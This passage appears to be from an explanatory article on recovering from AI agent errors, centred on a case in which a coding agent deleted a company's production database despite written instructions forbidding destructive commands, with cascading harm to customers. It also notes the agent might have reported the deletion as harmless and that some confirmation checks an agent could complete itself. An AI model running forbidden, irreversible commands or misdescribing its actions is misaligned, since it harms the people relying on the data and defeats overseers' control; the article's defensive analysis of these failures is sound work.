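The agent shouldn't be the only source of these facts. By its own account, Crane's agent thought it was deleting test data, so a notice it wrote would probably have described the deletion as harmless. Railway's systems could have checked whether a running service was using the volume. Shi and DiFranzo make a related point about people outside the company. A customer whose booking an agent has cancelled needs to know what the agent did, on whose authority, which organisation is responsible and how to have the action corrected, but has little use for the full technical log.

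The system must also enforce the person's answer. Jarmak points out that a system can record a reviewer's rejection without blocking the action. PocketOS had instructed its agent in writing not to run destructive commands unless a user asked, but the agent ran one anyway. Crane now wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. He also suggests having the user type the name of the volume, but this would be a weaker check because an agent could type the name itself.

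### What stopping an agent leaves behind

Stopping an agent prevents further actions but doesn't undo what it has already done, just as an automatic halt in trading leaves a firm holding the shares its software has bought. Nobody could realistically have stopped Crane's agent within nine seconds, and stopping it later would not have restored the database.

Stopping an agent can also leave a task half finished. If someone stops the retailer's agent after it has corrected the woman's record but before it has paid her, her file may show the dispute as settled while she is still owed $500. Whoever stops the agent therefore needs a list of the steps it has completed, those it hasn't started and those whose outcome is unknown. They can then check the unknown ones with the bank or the email service, and finish or undo the task.

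Few published designs cover how to undo an agent's actions. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers and technical documents about agents, chosen for their unusual detail. Forty clearly showed how agents use tools, but only two clearly showed a means of recovery. Companies may have recovery systems they don't describe publicly. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works relevant to agents that keep information between tasks. It found much more about storing and retrieving that information than about repairing it, and calls rollback "the rarest capability".

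### Costs and limits of undo

Every undo facility has a deadline. Under Railway's 48-hour rule, a customer who deletes a database at 4 p.m. on a Friday has until 4 p.m. on Sunday to undo the deletion, so a business that doesn't check until Monday will miss the deadline. Replit's *Data recovery* page lists seven days of history for a live database on the Core plan and 28 days on the more expensive Pro and Teams plans. A customer who notices a mistake on the tenth day can therefore recover from it only on Pro or Teams.

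Longer deadlines have drawbacks too. The company has to pay for storage, and it keeps data it has promised to delete. If the retailer keeps deleted passport scans for 28 days in case an agent has made a mistake, a thief has 28 more days to steal them. The retailer might reasonably choose two days for passport scans and much longer for order records, since a customer can send another scan but may not be able to reconstruct her orders.

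Backups are also useless if the agent can delete them along with the original. Jarmak advises keeping recovery data beyond the reach of anything that can damage the main copy. For PocketOS, this would have meant keeping a backup with another company, protected by a password that wasn't stored on any machine the agent could search.

Restoring can itself cause damage. Railway warns that restoring a volume backup removes any newer backups, though customers can review the change before applying it. Replit's rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, and it never restores a live database automatically. That default protects recent data from an accidental rollback, but a user in a hurry could restore the application and assume that the data had been restored too.

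Other effects spread beyond what the user can restore. Vanlightly's *Remediation* gives the examples of an email that the wrong person has already read and corrupted data that sets off further actions in other systems. After PocketOS went back to its old backup, its newest customers were missing from the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Railway restored the bookings on Sunday, after the firms had already had to serve those people without them.
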